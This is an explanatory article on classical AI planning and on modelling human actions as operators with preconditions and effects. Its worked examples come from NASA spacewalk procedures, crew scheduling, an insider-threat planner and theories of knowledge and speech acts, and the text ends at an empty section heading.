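# Human actions in AI planning: modelling them with preconditions and effects, and human review of the resulting plans

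## How a classical planner represents actions

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a goal. The program, called a planner, works from a description of the situation, the goal and each type of action available. Its uses include space exploration, machine tool calibration and urban traffic control (Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020, *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*).

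People as well as machines can carry out the actions in a plan. The planner needs to know when an action is possible and what it changes, and an engineer can write that down for a technician replacing a part as easily as for a program closing a valve. A plan can therefore mix automated and manual steps, and an organisation can have a person review and approve the whole plan before anyone acts on it. How much trust the plan deserves depends a good deal on how its steps are described. Classical planning, the oldest widely used way of describing them, comes from a robot project of around 1970.

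### Facts, states and operators

A fact is a statement about the world that is true or false at a given moment, such as "the power is off". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment. In the classical representation, as Ghallab, Nau and Traverso explain in their textbook chapter *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, the planner stores only the true facts and treats any others as false. It therefore cannot represent a fact as unknown. If "the door is open" is not in the state, the planner treats the door as not open, even if nobody has looked.

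An operator describes a type of action. It has preconditions, which are facts that must hold beforehand, and effects, which are facts that the action makes true (add effects) or false (delete effects). Most operators also have parameters for the people, objects and places involved. For example, "drive a vehicle from one city to another" is an operator, and filling in its parameters gives an action such as "drive the truck from Rome to Paris". The facts and operators together form the domain model, which is the planner's only information about how the world works. A goal is a set of facts that must hold at the end, and a plan is a sequence of actions.

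Two lines of set notation do most of the work. An action *a* can be carried out in a state *s* if and only if

pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*

and the state that follows is

*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

An action can be carried out only if the current state contains all its preconditions. It produces the next state by removing its delete effects from the current state and then adding its add effects. A plan is valid if, starting from the initial state, each action can be carried out in the state produced by the one before it, and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

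In an invented example that later sections also use, a unit in an equipment cabinet is faulty. Software controls the power supply, and a technician has to replace the unit by hand.

| Operator | Executor | Preconditions | Add effects | Delete effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut_power | software | power on | power off | power on |
| walk_to_cabinet | technician | at desk | at cabinet | at desk |
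| swap_unit | technician | at cabinet, power off, spare in hand, unit faulty | unit working | unit faulty, spare in hand |
| restore_power | software | power off | power on | power off |

"Unit working" means only that the unit is not faulty, whether or not it has power. "Power off" is a separate fact because the rule checks only for facts that are present. Some versions of the representation also allow negated preconditions, which hold when a fact is absent, so they could omit "power off".

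The goal is {power on, unit working}. The four-step plan below passes through these states:

| Step | State after the step |
|---|---|
| (initial state) | power on, unit faulty, at desk, spare in hand |
| 1. cut_power | power off, unit faulty, at desk, spare in hand |
| 2. walk_to_cabinet | power off, unit faulty, at cabinet, spare in hand |
| 3. swap_unit | power off, unit working, at cabinet |
| 4. restore_power | power on, unit working, at cabinet |

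The last state contains both goal facts, so the plan is valid. The technician's final location does not matter because it is not part of the goal. Walking to the cabinet before cutting the power would also be valid. Swapping the unit straight after cutting the power would be invalid, because the state at that point does not contain "at cabinet".

One goal fact, "power on", is true at the start, but the plan has to make it false and later restore it. A planner that never undid a goal fact already achieved could not find a plan to repair this unit. One way to find the plan is to work backwards from the missing facts. Only swap_unit adds "unit working". Two of its preconditions do not hold yet, and cut_power and walk_to_cabinet make them true. After the swap, "power on" is still false, and restore_power makes it true again.

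Finding a plan takes a moment with four operators, but it can be very hard in general. According to the textbook chapter, deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete if the model lists every action with its blanks already filled in, as the cabinet example does. This means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the operators still have blanks, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, and the memory needed can grow exponentially. Following a given plan through its states, as in the table, is easy by comparison.

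The seven facts in the example can form 128 different sets, but only 16 make sense. The model doesn't forbid the others, such as a state in which the power is both on and off. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso point out that such prohibitions are generally unnecessary, because properly written operators never lead from a sensible initial state to a nonsensical one. The operators in the example can reach only six states: the five in the table, and the one in which the technician has walked over while the power is still on. Whoever writes the operators is responsible for getting them right. If cut_power failed to delete "power on", the planner would keep both facts in the state and report no error.

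### The frame problem

The operator cut_power mentions only the power, yet the technician is still at the desk in the next state. In formal logic this does not follow, even though it seems too obvious to need stating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two formulas, one for an object's colour after someone paints it and one for its position after someone moves it. If someone paints a red object blue and then moves it to the garden, the formulas imply that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

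The obvious repair is to add a statement for every property an action leaves unchanged. Moving an object doesn't change its colour, for example. Logicians call these statements frame axioms, and M actions and N properties need nearly M × N of them. The job in the cabinet example takes only four steps, but its four actions and seven facts make 28 pairs. Nine pairs involve a change, so the other nineteen would each need an axiom. Omissions are a bigger worry than memory. Fleck notes in *Automated (classical) Planning* that anyone who writes out such long lists will leave something out. The frame problem is how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves alone.

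Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute ran into the frame problem while building Shakey, a mobile robot that pushed boxes between rooms. An earlier program by their colleague Cordell Green planned entirely by proving theorems, and the frame problem kept it from solving anything but trivial tasks. The STRIPS program (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) used logic only within a single state, to prove that a precondition or goal followed from the formulas describing that state. To get from one state to the next, it used an add list and a delete list. For instance, the operator for pushing an object deletes the old positions of the robot and the object and adds the new ones. All other formulas stay the same. In a test where the robot had to gather three boxes in one place, STRIPS found a plan of four actions, whereas Green's program had failed on the same version of the problem.

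The rule that an operator changes only the facts in its lists became known as the STRIPS assumption, and it is the second line of the set notation above. It keeps operators short, but it also means that the planner treats any omitted fact as unchanged. Suppose the cabinet has a lamp on the same supply as the unit. Unless cut_power includes "lamp on" among its delete effects, the lamp stays lit in every later state of the model, and the planner will assign the technician work that needs light when the lamp is actually off.

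STRIPS had a partial remedy for indirect effects of this kind. Its users marked some types of fact as basic, and the program stored each derived fact with the basic facts it depended on. Moving a box could therefore remove "box 1 is next to box 2" along with the old position. Fikes and Nilsson (1993), in *STRIPS, a retrospective*, still called their own solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed", and a satisfactory formal account took many years. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now treats the technical problem as more or less solved, though philosophers still argue over the wider problem of how any reasoner can tell what is relevant to an action. People writing operators face a difficulty closer to this wider problem, because the formalism carries unlisted facts forward correctly but cannot account for something the writer overlooked, such as the lamp.

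### What the classical model assumes

The STRIPS assumption is one of several simplifications. Nau (2025), in the lecture slides for *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, lists the usual ones: a finite world with a single actor, one action at a time, no explicit time, no uncertainty about effects, no outside events, and full knowledge of the current state. In the cabinet example, the planner starts from a single, correct initial state, swap_unit always works, and only the plan's actions change anything, so nobody else touches the power switch. The technician and the software carry out their actions separately, but the planner treats them as a single actor.

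Nau acknowledges that most real environments break these assumptions, but argues that the classical model's wrong predictions can be tolerable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. That is reasonable for a robot fetching parcels, but harder to accept when someone might reach into a live cabinet because the model wrongly predicted that the power would be off. Other kinds of planner do not assume that an action's effects are certain, but they require a larger search.

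A plan can also include actions that its executor cannot perform. Fikes and Nilsson warned readers not to confuse an operator, which only transforms a description during planning, with the routine that makes the robot move. In one of their test tasks, the robot had to turn on a light switch too high for it to reach. After 113 seconds of computing, STRIPS produced a plan of six actions in which the robot pushes a box to the switch, climbs on it and turns on the light. The real robot could not climb boxes. The plan was still valid because the domain model contained an operator for climbing, and a mechanical plan checker given that model would have passed it. The plan was also inefficient, since the robot climbs onto the box and off again before pushing it anywhere.

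### PDDL and durations

For years, research groups wrote domain models in their own notations, which made planners hard to compare. In 1998 Drew McDermott released the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, and it became the standard. It keeps the STRIPS idea of an action at its core and adds refinements such as types of object and negated preconditions. In PDDL the manual step of the example looks like this:

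```
(:action swap_unit
  :parameters (?t - technician ?u - unit)
  :precondition (and (at_cabinet ?t) (power_off)
                     (has_spare ?t) (faulty ?u))
  :effect (and (working ?u)
               (not (faulty ?u))
               (not (has_spare ?t))))
```

The names with question marks are the blanks. A separate problem description lists the actual people and objects, the initial state and the goal, so one set of operators can serve many problems. With two technicians and three units, this operator yields six possible actions. McDermott's maxim for the language was "physics, not advice". In *PDDL2.1*, Fox and Long take this to mean that a model should describe how the world behaves and leave the search method to the planner.

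PDDL2.1, the extension of PDDL that Fox and Long wrote for the 2002 planning competition, added numbers and durations. With numbers, a model can track fuel or money, and a problem can specify that the plan should use the least energy. In classical planning, actions are instantaneous and never overlap. A durative action has a start and an end, and other actions can run in between. The modeller has to specify whether each condition must hold at the start, at the end, or throughout.

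For manual work, that choice can affect safety. Suppose swap_unit takes ten minutes and requires "power off" only at the start. A planner looking for the quickest plan may then schedule restore_power for minute three, while the technician is still working, and the plan would be valid. Requiring "power off" throughout the swap prevents this. The problem doesn't arise in the untimed version of the example, because restore_power cannot begin until the swap is over.

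### Hierarchical planners

A classical planner may combine its operators in any order that satisfies their preconditions. A hierarchical planner starts with a task, such as "replace the unit", and uses recipes called methods to break it into smaller tasks until only directly executable actions remain. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) uses the same textbook's definition of a method, which consists of a name, the task it applies to, its preconditions and a list of subtasks. One method for "replace the unit" might have the subtasks "isolate the cabinet", "go to the cabinet", "swap the unit" and "restore the power". "Isolate the cabinet" could in turn have two methods, one in which software cuts the power and one in which the technician pulls a breaker by hand. The resulting plan is still a sequence of actions with preconditions and effects.

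Methods narrow the search, which makes planning fast. Nau mentions that the video game *Killzone 2* used a hierarchical planner to direct squads of enemies and replanned several times a second. However, the planner finds only the plans that its methods allow. If the method puts isolation first, the planner never finds the equally valid plan in which the technician walks over first. It also finds no plan for a task with no applicable method, even where the operators would suffice.

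Methods look like advice under McDermott's maxim. The original PDDL included a notation for them, but it never caught on, partly because hierarchical planners differed too much in what they put into their models. The objection that methods are advice is weaker for human work. The tree of tasks and subtasks encodes what *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes as "standard operating procedures", and a maintenance crew may be under orders to isolate a cabinet before anyone approaches it. The order of steps is then part of the job, so a planner free to rearrange them would be solving a different problem.

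## Writing a person's task as a planning operator

Organisations that want a planner to schedule human work have often already written that work down as procedures. On crewed spacecraft, people traditionally read these from paper or a static display. In *Procedures as a Gateway to Spacecraft Autonomy*, Kortenkamp, Bonasso and Schreckenghost proposed rewriting procedures so that either a person or a computer could carry them out, and NASA developed a Procedure Representation Language for this.

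A procedure that a person can follow needs more work before a planner can use it as an operator. *Planning for Human Execution of Procedures Using ANML* (Boddy and Bonasso, 2010) describes this work for spacewalks at the International Space Station, using ANML, a planning language that NASA was developing at the time. The test case was a six-hour spacewalk in which two astronauts left the airlock, retrieved an external light, moved an equipment cart, replaced a power converter and went back inside. Controllers on the ground had to shut down the old converter and power up the new one from a console, so the plan included their commands as well as the astronauts' manual work.

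### What the written procedure leaves out

The procedure for leaving the airlock has four steps: open the thermal cover, go out, attach the tether to a ring on the left of the suit, and verify the tether. These instructions are enough for a trained astronaut but not for a planner, because they don't state when each step is possible or what it achieves.

Bonasso, Boddy and Kortenkamp (2009), in *Enhancing NASA's Procedure Representation Language to Support Planning Operations*, describe how the team got the rest. They discussed each step with the flight controller responsible for it, then rewrote the procedure with the missing information included. For the airlock exit, this added the following:

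- The purpose is to get a crew member from inside the station to outside the airlock.
- The exit typically takes 4 minutes.
- There must be a safety tether outside that nobody is using.
- The thermal cover is open afterwards.

The operator should also record the task's purpose, because a planner selects an operator for its effects and not all of them are the objective. Leaving an airlock, for example, has several effects, including an open thermal cover, which is not the reason for leaving. Bonasso and colleagues therefore tagged the effects that were the real objective of each procedure. For those, the planner adds an explicit check to the plan and signals a failure if the check shows that the objective was not achieved.

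The written procedure mentions a tether but omits the requirement that it be free. Without that precondition, a planner could assign both astronauts the same tether. The tether stays in use after the four minutes, so the model has to keep it reserved until a later action unhooks it. Length also matters because a safety tether reaches 55 feet, and an astronaut who needs to work farther away has to go to another tether, usually an 85-foot one, and swap.

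The interviews also showed that the official procedures were too large for planning, and that controllers planned with pieces of them. Shutting down the converter, for example, includes some tasks that controllers can do many hours ahead and others that they do when the astronauts are 30 minutes away. A single operator for the whole shutdown could not separate the two. The team ended up with 78 procedures for one spacewalk and the ground work supporting it. The spacewalk has 48 lowest-level procedures and 13 intermediate ones that group them, and the power controllers have 10 lowest-level and 7 intermediate ones. Two flight controllers provided the expertise, and building the procedures and the vocabulary of facts and objects took a year.

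### One operator, field by field

Since interviews on this scale are slow, the same team designed a dialogue that would let flight controllers add the planning information themselves. The controllers had written the procedures but knew little or nothing about automated planning. Bonasso and Boddy (2010), in *Eliciting Planning Information from Subject Matter Experts*, illustrate it with a procedure called extract-item-to-bag, in which an astronaut unbolts a light from the station and stows it in a bag. These are the fields, in roughly the order in which the editing program fills them:

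| Field | How the program obtains it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | controller picks from a list | crew member has extracted object to bag |
| Agent and parameters | program derives them from the intent | a crew member, an object, a bag |
| Tools | controller picks from a catalogue | power grip tool |
| Possession | program asks what the crew member must hold | the bag and the tool |
| Co-location | program asks what must be in the same place | the crew member and the object |
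| Object type | controller narrows it in a menu | this kind of light |
| Side effects | program asks whether the bag will contain anything | the object |
| Duration | controller enters minutes or a formula | 12 minutes |
| Description | controller types it | a sentence in plain English |

The program's form has questions about possession, location and containment, the most common conditions, each with a menu of answers. It has no open question about what must be true before the procedure can start. The menus make the form easy to fill in, but they steer the controller towards conditions the designers expected.

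For most operators, the intent is an ordinary fact, such as "the astronaut is at the worksite". Bonasso and Boddy found no such fact for extraction, so the intent in this example is that the astronaut has completed the action. As a result, no other operator can satisfy it. If someone later added a robot that unbolts lights and bags them, the light would be in the bag but the goal would remain unsatisfied, because only the astronaut's extraction operator adds the fact "extracted".

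Bonasso and Boddy's program could translate the completed form into several planning languages. In standard PDDL, with simplified names, the operator looks like this:

```
(:durative-action extract_item_to_bag
  :parameters (?a - crew ?light - station_light ?bag - bag
               ?tool - grip_tool ?place - location)
  :duration (= ?duration 12)
  :condition (and (at start (located ?a ?place))
                  (at start (located ?light ?place))
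                  (at start (holds ?a ?bag))
                  (at start (holds ?a ?tool)))
  :effect (and (at end (extracted ?a ?light ?bag))
               (at end (in_bag ?light ?bag))))
```

In 2010 the dialogue was still a design, and the sample answers came from the team's own model, not a trial with controllers. A follow-up paper, *Ontological Models To Support Planning Operations*, describes the dialogue as a working part of the procedure editor.

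### Errors in the operator

The operator has no delete effects, so the fact that the light is at the worksite remains in the state when the action adds "light in bag". Even after the astronaut carries the bag back to the airlock, the light in the model is still at the worksite. An astronaut who returned there with the tool and a second bag would meet all the preconditions for extracting the same light again. A planner could schedule this second extraction, and a plan checker would accept it.

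Boddy and Bonasso avoid this mistake in their operator for picking up an item, which replaces the item's location with the value "possessed". The dialogue makes the mistake easy to make because its questions cover what will be true at the end, but never what will stop being true. A controller is unlikely to mention that a light in a bag is no longer bolted to the station, because this is obvious to anyone who has handled one.

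Another problem is that the conditions apply only at the start, so during the twelve minutes a planner could pass the tool to the other astronaut, or send the first one along the handrails while the unbolting supposedly continues. Bonasso and Boddy knew this, but they treated every condition as a start condition for the time being because they had not yet worked out how to ask controllers about timing. By contrast, Boddy and Bonasso's operator for bolting in the new converter requires the astronaut to hold the tool for the full 15 minutes. But when they rewrite that operator to include a check of the finished work, the tool requirement covers only the start. They don't comment on the change, which looks like a slip.

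The team intended to look for errors by running a planner on sample situations and investigating whenever it found no valid plan. That should catch a missing add effect, which can leave the planner with no way to reach a goal. A missing delete effect leaves an old fact in the state. As long as the preconditions and goals only require facts to be present, this can never invalidate a plan, but it can make an impossible plan count as valid. The planner would still find a plan, so the test would miss the error. A controller who read the plan might notice that it removes the same light twice.

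### Decomposing a task into actions or goals

Extracting the light is the last part of the larger task of retrieving it. The obvious recipe for retrieval lists three actions: pick up a bag, travel along the handrails to the light, and extract the light. This works if the astronaut starts with empty hands. If the astronaut is already holding a bag, the plan still includes picking one up, because the recipe always produces the same three actions.

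Bonasso and Boddy preferred to list goals where they could. Their version requires that the astronaut has the bag, is at the light, and has extracted the light into the bag. The planner adds an action only for a goal that does not already hold, so the same list of goals can produce different plans. An astronaut who already has a bag gets a plan of two steps. If the astronaut is also standing on the station's robotic arm, the first step becomes a ride on the arm, because the recipe doesn't specify how to reach the light.

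A list of goals offers this flexibility but leaves more for the modeller to define. The modeller must decide how long each goal has to stay true once the planner has achieved it. If it need not last until the next step, a plan can satisfy "has the bag" and then let the astronaut put the bag down before travelling. Boddy and Bonasso also ask whether an earlier goal still matters if a later one already holds. Some planners have built-in answers to such questions, but in ANML the modeller has to supply them. Boddy and Bonasso found a workaround that keeps each goal true until the next step, but they describe it as messy.

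Modellers can also mix recipes with ordinary preconditions. In one of Boddy and Bonasso's examples, an astronaut called Bob has to stow a tool at the airlock. The recipe contains only "pick up" and "put away". Bob is 60 units from the tool and can travel at most 50 along the handrails, but there is an equipment cart 30 units away. The planner sends him to the cart by handrail and then to the tool by cart. It adds this detour, which is not in any recipe, to meet the precondition that Bob must be where the tool is.

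### Dividing work between people and machines

In the original procedure language, each procedure specified its own actor. Bonasso and colleagues turned the actor into a parameter that the planner fills in with a particular astronaut, so dividing the labour becomes part of the planning problem. The parameter's type determines who is eligible. In the cabinet example, swap_unit requires a technician, but if the modeller widened the type to include a repair robot, the planner could assign either. Preconditions can restrict eligibility further. The spacewalk model, for instance, has a fact for a person's training, though a human step may have other requirements too.

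When several candidates are eligible for a task, the planner must choose among them. It can do this by minimising a metric, such as total cost or total time, using the numeric features that Fox and Long added to PDDL. Extending the cabinet example with made-up numbers shows how a planner can use a metric to assign work.

Suppose the technician can isolate the cabinet by hand, taking 3 minutes to open a breaker and 3 to close it. Software can switch the power instantly, but only for the whole row of cabinets, and the modeller sets the cost of that disruption at 20. If a minute of the technician's time costs 2, the manual route adds 12 to the cost of the plan, so the planner assigns the job to the technician. At 4 a minute, it adds 24, so the planner uses the software. The walk and the swap don't affect the choice because both plans include them.

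Changing the metric can change which plan is best. The software can cut the power during the walk, so if the walk takes 5 minutes and the swap takes 10, the whole job takes 15 minutes, compared with 21 using the manual breaker. A planner that minimises total time will therefore choose the software, however little the technician's time costs.

The plan is only as sensible as the costs the modeller assigns to actions. An action with no assigned cost is free, so if the model includes the cost of electricity but not wages, the planner will give people every job they are eligible for. Tiredness, or the unpleasantness of walking to a cabinet at three in the morning, affects the plan only if somebody models it as a cost or a constraint.

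Durations can also depend on the executor. The spacewalk model computes travel time from the agent, the two locations and the means of travel. At first the agent had to be a crew member, but Bonasso and colleagues wanted the function to cover non-human agents eventually. A planner could then compare an astronaut's trip along the handrails with a robot's.

### Crew schedules and a hostile insider

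The International Planning Competition (2008) included a domain called Crew Planning, which involves scheduling a crew's whole day rather than a single spacewalk. Two of its contests used the domain. In one, the aim was to produce plans with the shortest total time. In the other, each goal had a value, and a planner could skip a goal if its value didn't justify the actions needed to achieve it.

The Crew Planning domain was hard for many of the planners. It had 30 problems in each contest, each worth up to one point. In the shortest-time contest, SGPlan 6 scored 22.97, while two of the six competing planners scored 5 or less. In the other contest, only the best possible plans counted. The top score there was 16, and Gamer, the overall winner of that contest, scored 4. These scores measure how well the programs searched a given model, not whether an astronaut could follow the resulting schedules.

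Barreiro, Jones and Schaffer, in *Peer-to-peer planning for space mission control*, describe a NASA prototype that had to take that question more seriously. Its model of a crew member's day has a fixed pattern:

| Activity | Time |
|---|---|
| Sleep | 8.5 hours |
| After waking, including breakfast | 90 minutes |
| Planning conference with mission control | about 15 minutes |
| Lunch, together if possible | 1 hour |
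| Exercise | 2.5 hours |
| Before sleep, including dinner | 2 hours |

This leaves about eight and a quarter hours for everything else, such as experiments, maintenance and medical conferences. Crew members have some freedom to choose when and how they exercise, and to split the exercise into two sessions. The prototype generated a four-day plan for a crew of three. It exchanged information with a separate power-planning program, which was not allowed to add sleep to the crew's schedule. People also controlled the station's actual short-term plan, and at least three had to approve any change to it.

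This model describes people's work in less detail than the spacewalk model but covers more of their lives. It treats rest and meals as activities that take up time, as repairs do. Barreiro and colleagues list a stable schedule, personal time and preferences about exercise equipment among the planners' objectives, alongside the science. An operator for extracting a light would include none of these, though they may determine who is available to do it.

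Planners can also model adversaries. In *Course of Action Generation for Cyber Security Using Classical Planning*, Boddy, Gohde and colleagues (2005) built a system to predict how a malicious employee might obtain a secret document, so that defenders could fix the weaknesses it exposed. The model covers the building, the computer network and the staff, including what people know and whose instructions they trust. It has 56 operators and 124 predicates (templates for facts), and a typical problem uses 200 to 300 facts. The nine reported plans have 18 to 44 steps, and the planner found each in less than five seconds.

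Some of those steps are taken by colleagues who aren't involved in the scheme. A classical planner chooses the actions of everyone in its model, so its plan can depend on an innocent administrator doing something convenient at the right moment. Assuming this is usefully pessimistic when an analyst is looking for weaknesses, but it would be too optimistic in a maintenance plan.

The hardest decision for Boddy and colleagues was how much detail to include. A very abstract model produced two-step plans from which the analyst learned nothing, while a very detailed one produced plans full of trivia, took a lot of work to build, and needed extensive rework after even minor changes to the network. With advice from domain experts, they settled on a level in between. The experts approved the level of detail but thought the model was too small for real use. Informal estimates were that it would have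 to grow about tenfold.

The number of possible actions grows quickly as a modeller adds people, tools and places to an operator as parameters. An operator with nine parameters and three candidates for each gives 3⁹, or 19,683, possible actions. In one series of tests, going from 83 objects to 231 raised the number of actions from 7,433 to nearly 200,000, and planning time from 0.64 seconds to 157 seconds. Part of the increase in time came from the computer running out of memory. Boddy and colleagues limited this growth by splitting large operators into sequences of smaller ones.

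They also rejected hierarchical planning because they wanted to find combinations of actions that nobody had thought of. The spacewalk team, which included Boddy, chose hierarchical planning because there seemed to be only a few legal ways to do each task.

For the insider model, Boddy and colleagues experimented with general rules about physical objects, such as the rule that a key someone is carrying is no longer lying in a room. The modeller writes only that the person now has the key, and a program uses the rule to add the delete effect. A similar rule for objects in bags would have deleted the light's old location at the worksite without the modeller having to remember to do so. Modellers would still need to revisit old operators when a new one depends on an effect that the old ones should have had, but that nobody included because nothing used it.

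### The qualification problem

Even with its effects corrected, the extraction operator would have an incomplete list of preconditions. The astronaut needs a bag and a tool, but the tool's battery must also have charge, the bolts must not have seized, and the bag must be large enough. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called the difficulty of listing everything that could prevent an action from working the qualification problem in the late 1970s. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other, and the list of conditions can be extended indefinitely. The frame problem is a separate difficulty, which concerns what an action leaves unchanged.

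McCarthy's answer was circumscription, a form of reasoning that assumes nothing prevents an action unless the known facts imply that something does. A classical planner uses a cruder version of this assumption, in which an action works whenever its listed preconditions hold and any other obstacle is ignored. This makes planning possible, but the modeller has to decide which preconditions to list.

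A reasonable test for including a precondition is whether it could change the plan. "Tether free" passes because one astronaut can take the tether that another needs when exiting, and the planner can respond by choosing a different one. "Power off" passes because one operator makes it true and another makes it false. "Bolts not seized" fails if the model has no operator for freeing bolts, no alternative to removing them, and no information about which bolts have seized. The planner would then produce the same plan with or without the condition, so adding it would only make the model larger.

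Someone may still need to check a condition that the planning model leaves out. Bonasso and colleagues distinguish the preconditions a planner uses from "go-conditions", which someone must verify just before a step begins. Whether or not a go-condition is also a planning precondition, the planner inserts an explicit check for it into the plan, and the condition appears in the procedure that the crew follows. Effects can have checks too. In one version of the converter operator, the astronaut spends 15 minutes bolting in the unit and then at least another minute verifying the installation. Another version includes the check in the 15 minutes.

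The test depends on what else is in the model. A cabinet model can ignore whether the floor is dry as long as no operator makes it wet. Once someone adds an operator for washing the floor, swap_unit needs a precondition that the floor is dry, but the person who adds that operator may never have looked at swap_unit.

It makes sense to use both kinds of condition for dangerous work. The planner needs "power off" as a precondition, or it may send the technician to a live cabinet. The technician should still test for voltage before reaching in, because "power off" is in the state only as a predicted effect of cut_power.

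## Ability, knowledge and willingness as conditions of a human step

So far, swap_unit requires the technician to be at the cabinet with a spare while the power is off. A technician can meet these conditions and still not replace the unit, perhaps because nobody has told them which unit is faulty, or because their shift has ended and they want to go home. Four further conditions matter when a person carries out a step:

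| Condition | Fact for swap_unit | If the fact is false | A step that could make it true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | can lift the unit | the technician fails | a colleague comes to help |
| Knowledge | knows which unit is faulty | the technician gives up or pulls out the wrong one | the technician reads a fault light |
| Willingness | has agreed to do it | nothing happens | someone asks, and the technician agrees |
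| Permission | has a work permit | the swap works, but should not have gone ahead | a supervisor issues a permit |

Ability is the easiest of the three conditions to model. It seldom changes while a plan is running, so the modeller can record it in the initial state, as the spacewalk team did with astronauts' training. Knowledge and willingness can change within minutes, often because of something else in the plan.

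### Knowing which action to take

Anyone who can turn a dial is physically able to open a combination safe. A planner that considers only physical conditions would therefore accept "dial the combination" as a plan for anyone standing in front of the safe. Moore (1985), in *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, used this example to argue that the knowledge an action requires is knowledge of which action to take. Someone can know that dialling the combination would open the safe and still not know which numbers to dial. The analysis also appeared as a book chapter, *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action*.

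Moore made this precise with possible worlds, which are the ways things could be. A person knows a statement if it is true in every world compatible with what they know. Suppose Ann is at the safe. She knows that it has a combination, but it is 12-40-7 in one of the worlds compatible with her knowledge and 31-5-22 in another. With K for "Ann knows that", the difference lies in the order of two symbols:

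| Formula | Meaning | True of Ann? |
|---|---|---|
| K ∃*c* (combination = *c*) | Ann knows that the safe has some combination | yes |
| ∃*c* K (combination = *c*) | there is a particular combination that Ann knows to be the right one | no |

Ann can open the safe by dialling only if the lower formula is true. When it is true, the same sequence of numbers opens the safe in every world compatible with her knowledge, so she knows of a specific action that will work.

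In general, a person can achieve a goal by an action if they know which specific action it is and that the goal would hold afterwards. In longer plans, people often find out what to do along the way, so Moore also counts someone as able if they know what to do first and know that they will then be able to achieve the goal with the remaining steps. For example, if Ann has the combination to a safe on a piece of paper, she can open the safe by reading the paper and dialling, even though she does not yet know the numbers.

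On this account, modellers don't normally need to list knowledge preconditions, because a general theory can derive them. Moore defines putting one block on another as moving the hand to the first block's location, grasping it, moving the hand to the top of the second block and letting go. Because the definition mentions these locations, the theory implies that the executor must know them. A classical planner has no theory of knowledge, so the modeller has to write "knows which unit is faulty" as an ordinary fact and supply operators that add it.

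Moore's discussion of litmus paper shows a problem with this shortcut. To learn from litmus paper whether a solution is acidic, a person must know that someone has done the test, see the colour, and know how the colour depends on acidity. Someone who finds a red strip on the table learns only that the strip is red. Moore wanted a formalism that could infer what a test reveals from these separate pieces of knowledge, without the modeller having to stipulate it. An operator that adds "knows which unit is faulty" whenever the technician looks at a fault light stipulates the result, so in the model even a newcomer who does not know what the light means learns which unit is faulty.

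Moore's theory is also idealised, since it assumes that people draw every logical conclusion from what they know. It does allow for people who are mistaken without realising it. A technician who is sure that unit 2 is faulty, when the fault is in unit 3, does not know that they lack the knowledge and so has no reason to ask. A plan that relies on the technician to ask would fail, but one that includes an explicit step to check the fault light could still work. Tracking such false beliefs while a plan is running is a harder problem that belongs with execution.

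*Knowledge Preconditions for Actions and Plans* (Morgenstern, 1987) extended the analysis to plans that rely on other people. The planner need not know how to do a step that someone else will do, but must know that the other person has the necessary knowledge and have good reason to expect them to act. If Ann knows that the accountant knows the combination, she can plan to get the safe open without learning it herself, as long as she has some way to get the accountant to open it, such as asking.

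Reasoning formally about such plans is laborious. Davis and Morgenstern (2005), in *A First-Order Theory of Communication Multi-Agent Plans*, needed a separate appendix to prove a single plan correct, though they call the proof "neither difficult nor deep".

### Asking someone to act

A planner can include a request in a plan if it has an operator for requesting. *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (Cohen and Perrault, 1979) defines operators for requesting and informing, which philosophers call speech acts because the speaker does something by speaking. In this system, every ordinary action has a "want" precondition as well as the usual ones, so John can leave a room only if he is in it and wants to leave. If the planner doesn't believe that he already wants to, it has to add a step to make him want to, such as a request.

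Slightly simplified, the operators are:

| Operator | Preconditions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Request | speaker believes the hearer can do the action | hearer believes the speaker wants it done |
| Cause to want | hearer believes the speaker wants it done, and believes they can do it | hearer wants to do it |
| Inform | speaker believes the statement | hearer believes that the speaker believes it |
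| Convince | hearer believes that the speaker believes the statement | hearer believes it |

A request changes only what the hearer believes about the speaker. If John understands that someone wants him to leave but stays where he is, the speaker has still made a request. Cohen and Perrault define requests this way because speakers cannot directly control their hearers' beliefs and goals.

The plan still needs John to want to leave, and "cause to want" provides this. It works on anyone who knows what the speaker wants and believes they can do it, so the hearer cannot refuse. Cohen and Perrault admit that this "trivializes the process it is intended to model". "Convince" succeeds just as easily, and they point out the odd result that a speaker can lie to a hearer, see that the hearer believes the lie, and then come to believe it too because the hearer does.

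The same operators can produce questions, which Cohen and Perrault treat as requests to inform. To ask Joe where Mary is, the planner must believe that there is a particular place where Joe believes Mary is, but it need not know which place. This has the same form as the lower formula about the safe, with belief instead of knowledge.

Requests can also go through an intermediary, as in "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is". In Cohen and Perrault's early definitions, the planner could ask this only if it already knew that the intermediary thought Tom knew. They removed the requirement because a hearer can infer the speaker's assumptions from the request. But if Tom does not know where the key is, learning that other people think he does won't help him. Likewise, a technician can infer from a work order to "swap the faulty unit" that someone assumes they know which unit is faulty, but this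 doesn't help them identify it.

Story planning offers another way to handle willingness. An ordinary planner will have characters do whatever leads to the author's chosen ending, whether or not they have a reason to. Riedl and Young (2010), in *Narrative Planning*, built a planner that accepts a character's deliberate action only if it serves one of the character's goals, and something in the story must explain why the character has that goal. In their main example, the story must end with King Jafar married to Jasmine and a genie dead. Jafar falls in love with Jasmine and sends a loyal knight, Aladdin, to fetch a magic lamp. The genie from the lamp then casts a spell that makes Jasmine love Jafar, so she has a reason to marry him. Aladdin kills the genie because it looks threatening.

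The same test would be useful for a maintenance plan because it would rule out convenient help from colleagues, like the administrator's in the insider model, unless the model contained a reason for them to help. However, having a reason is much weaker than consenting, since Jasmine passes the test because of a spell.

### The cabinet plan with knowledge and agreement

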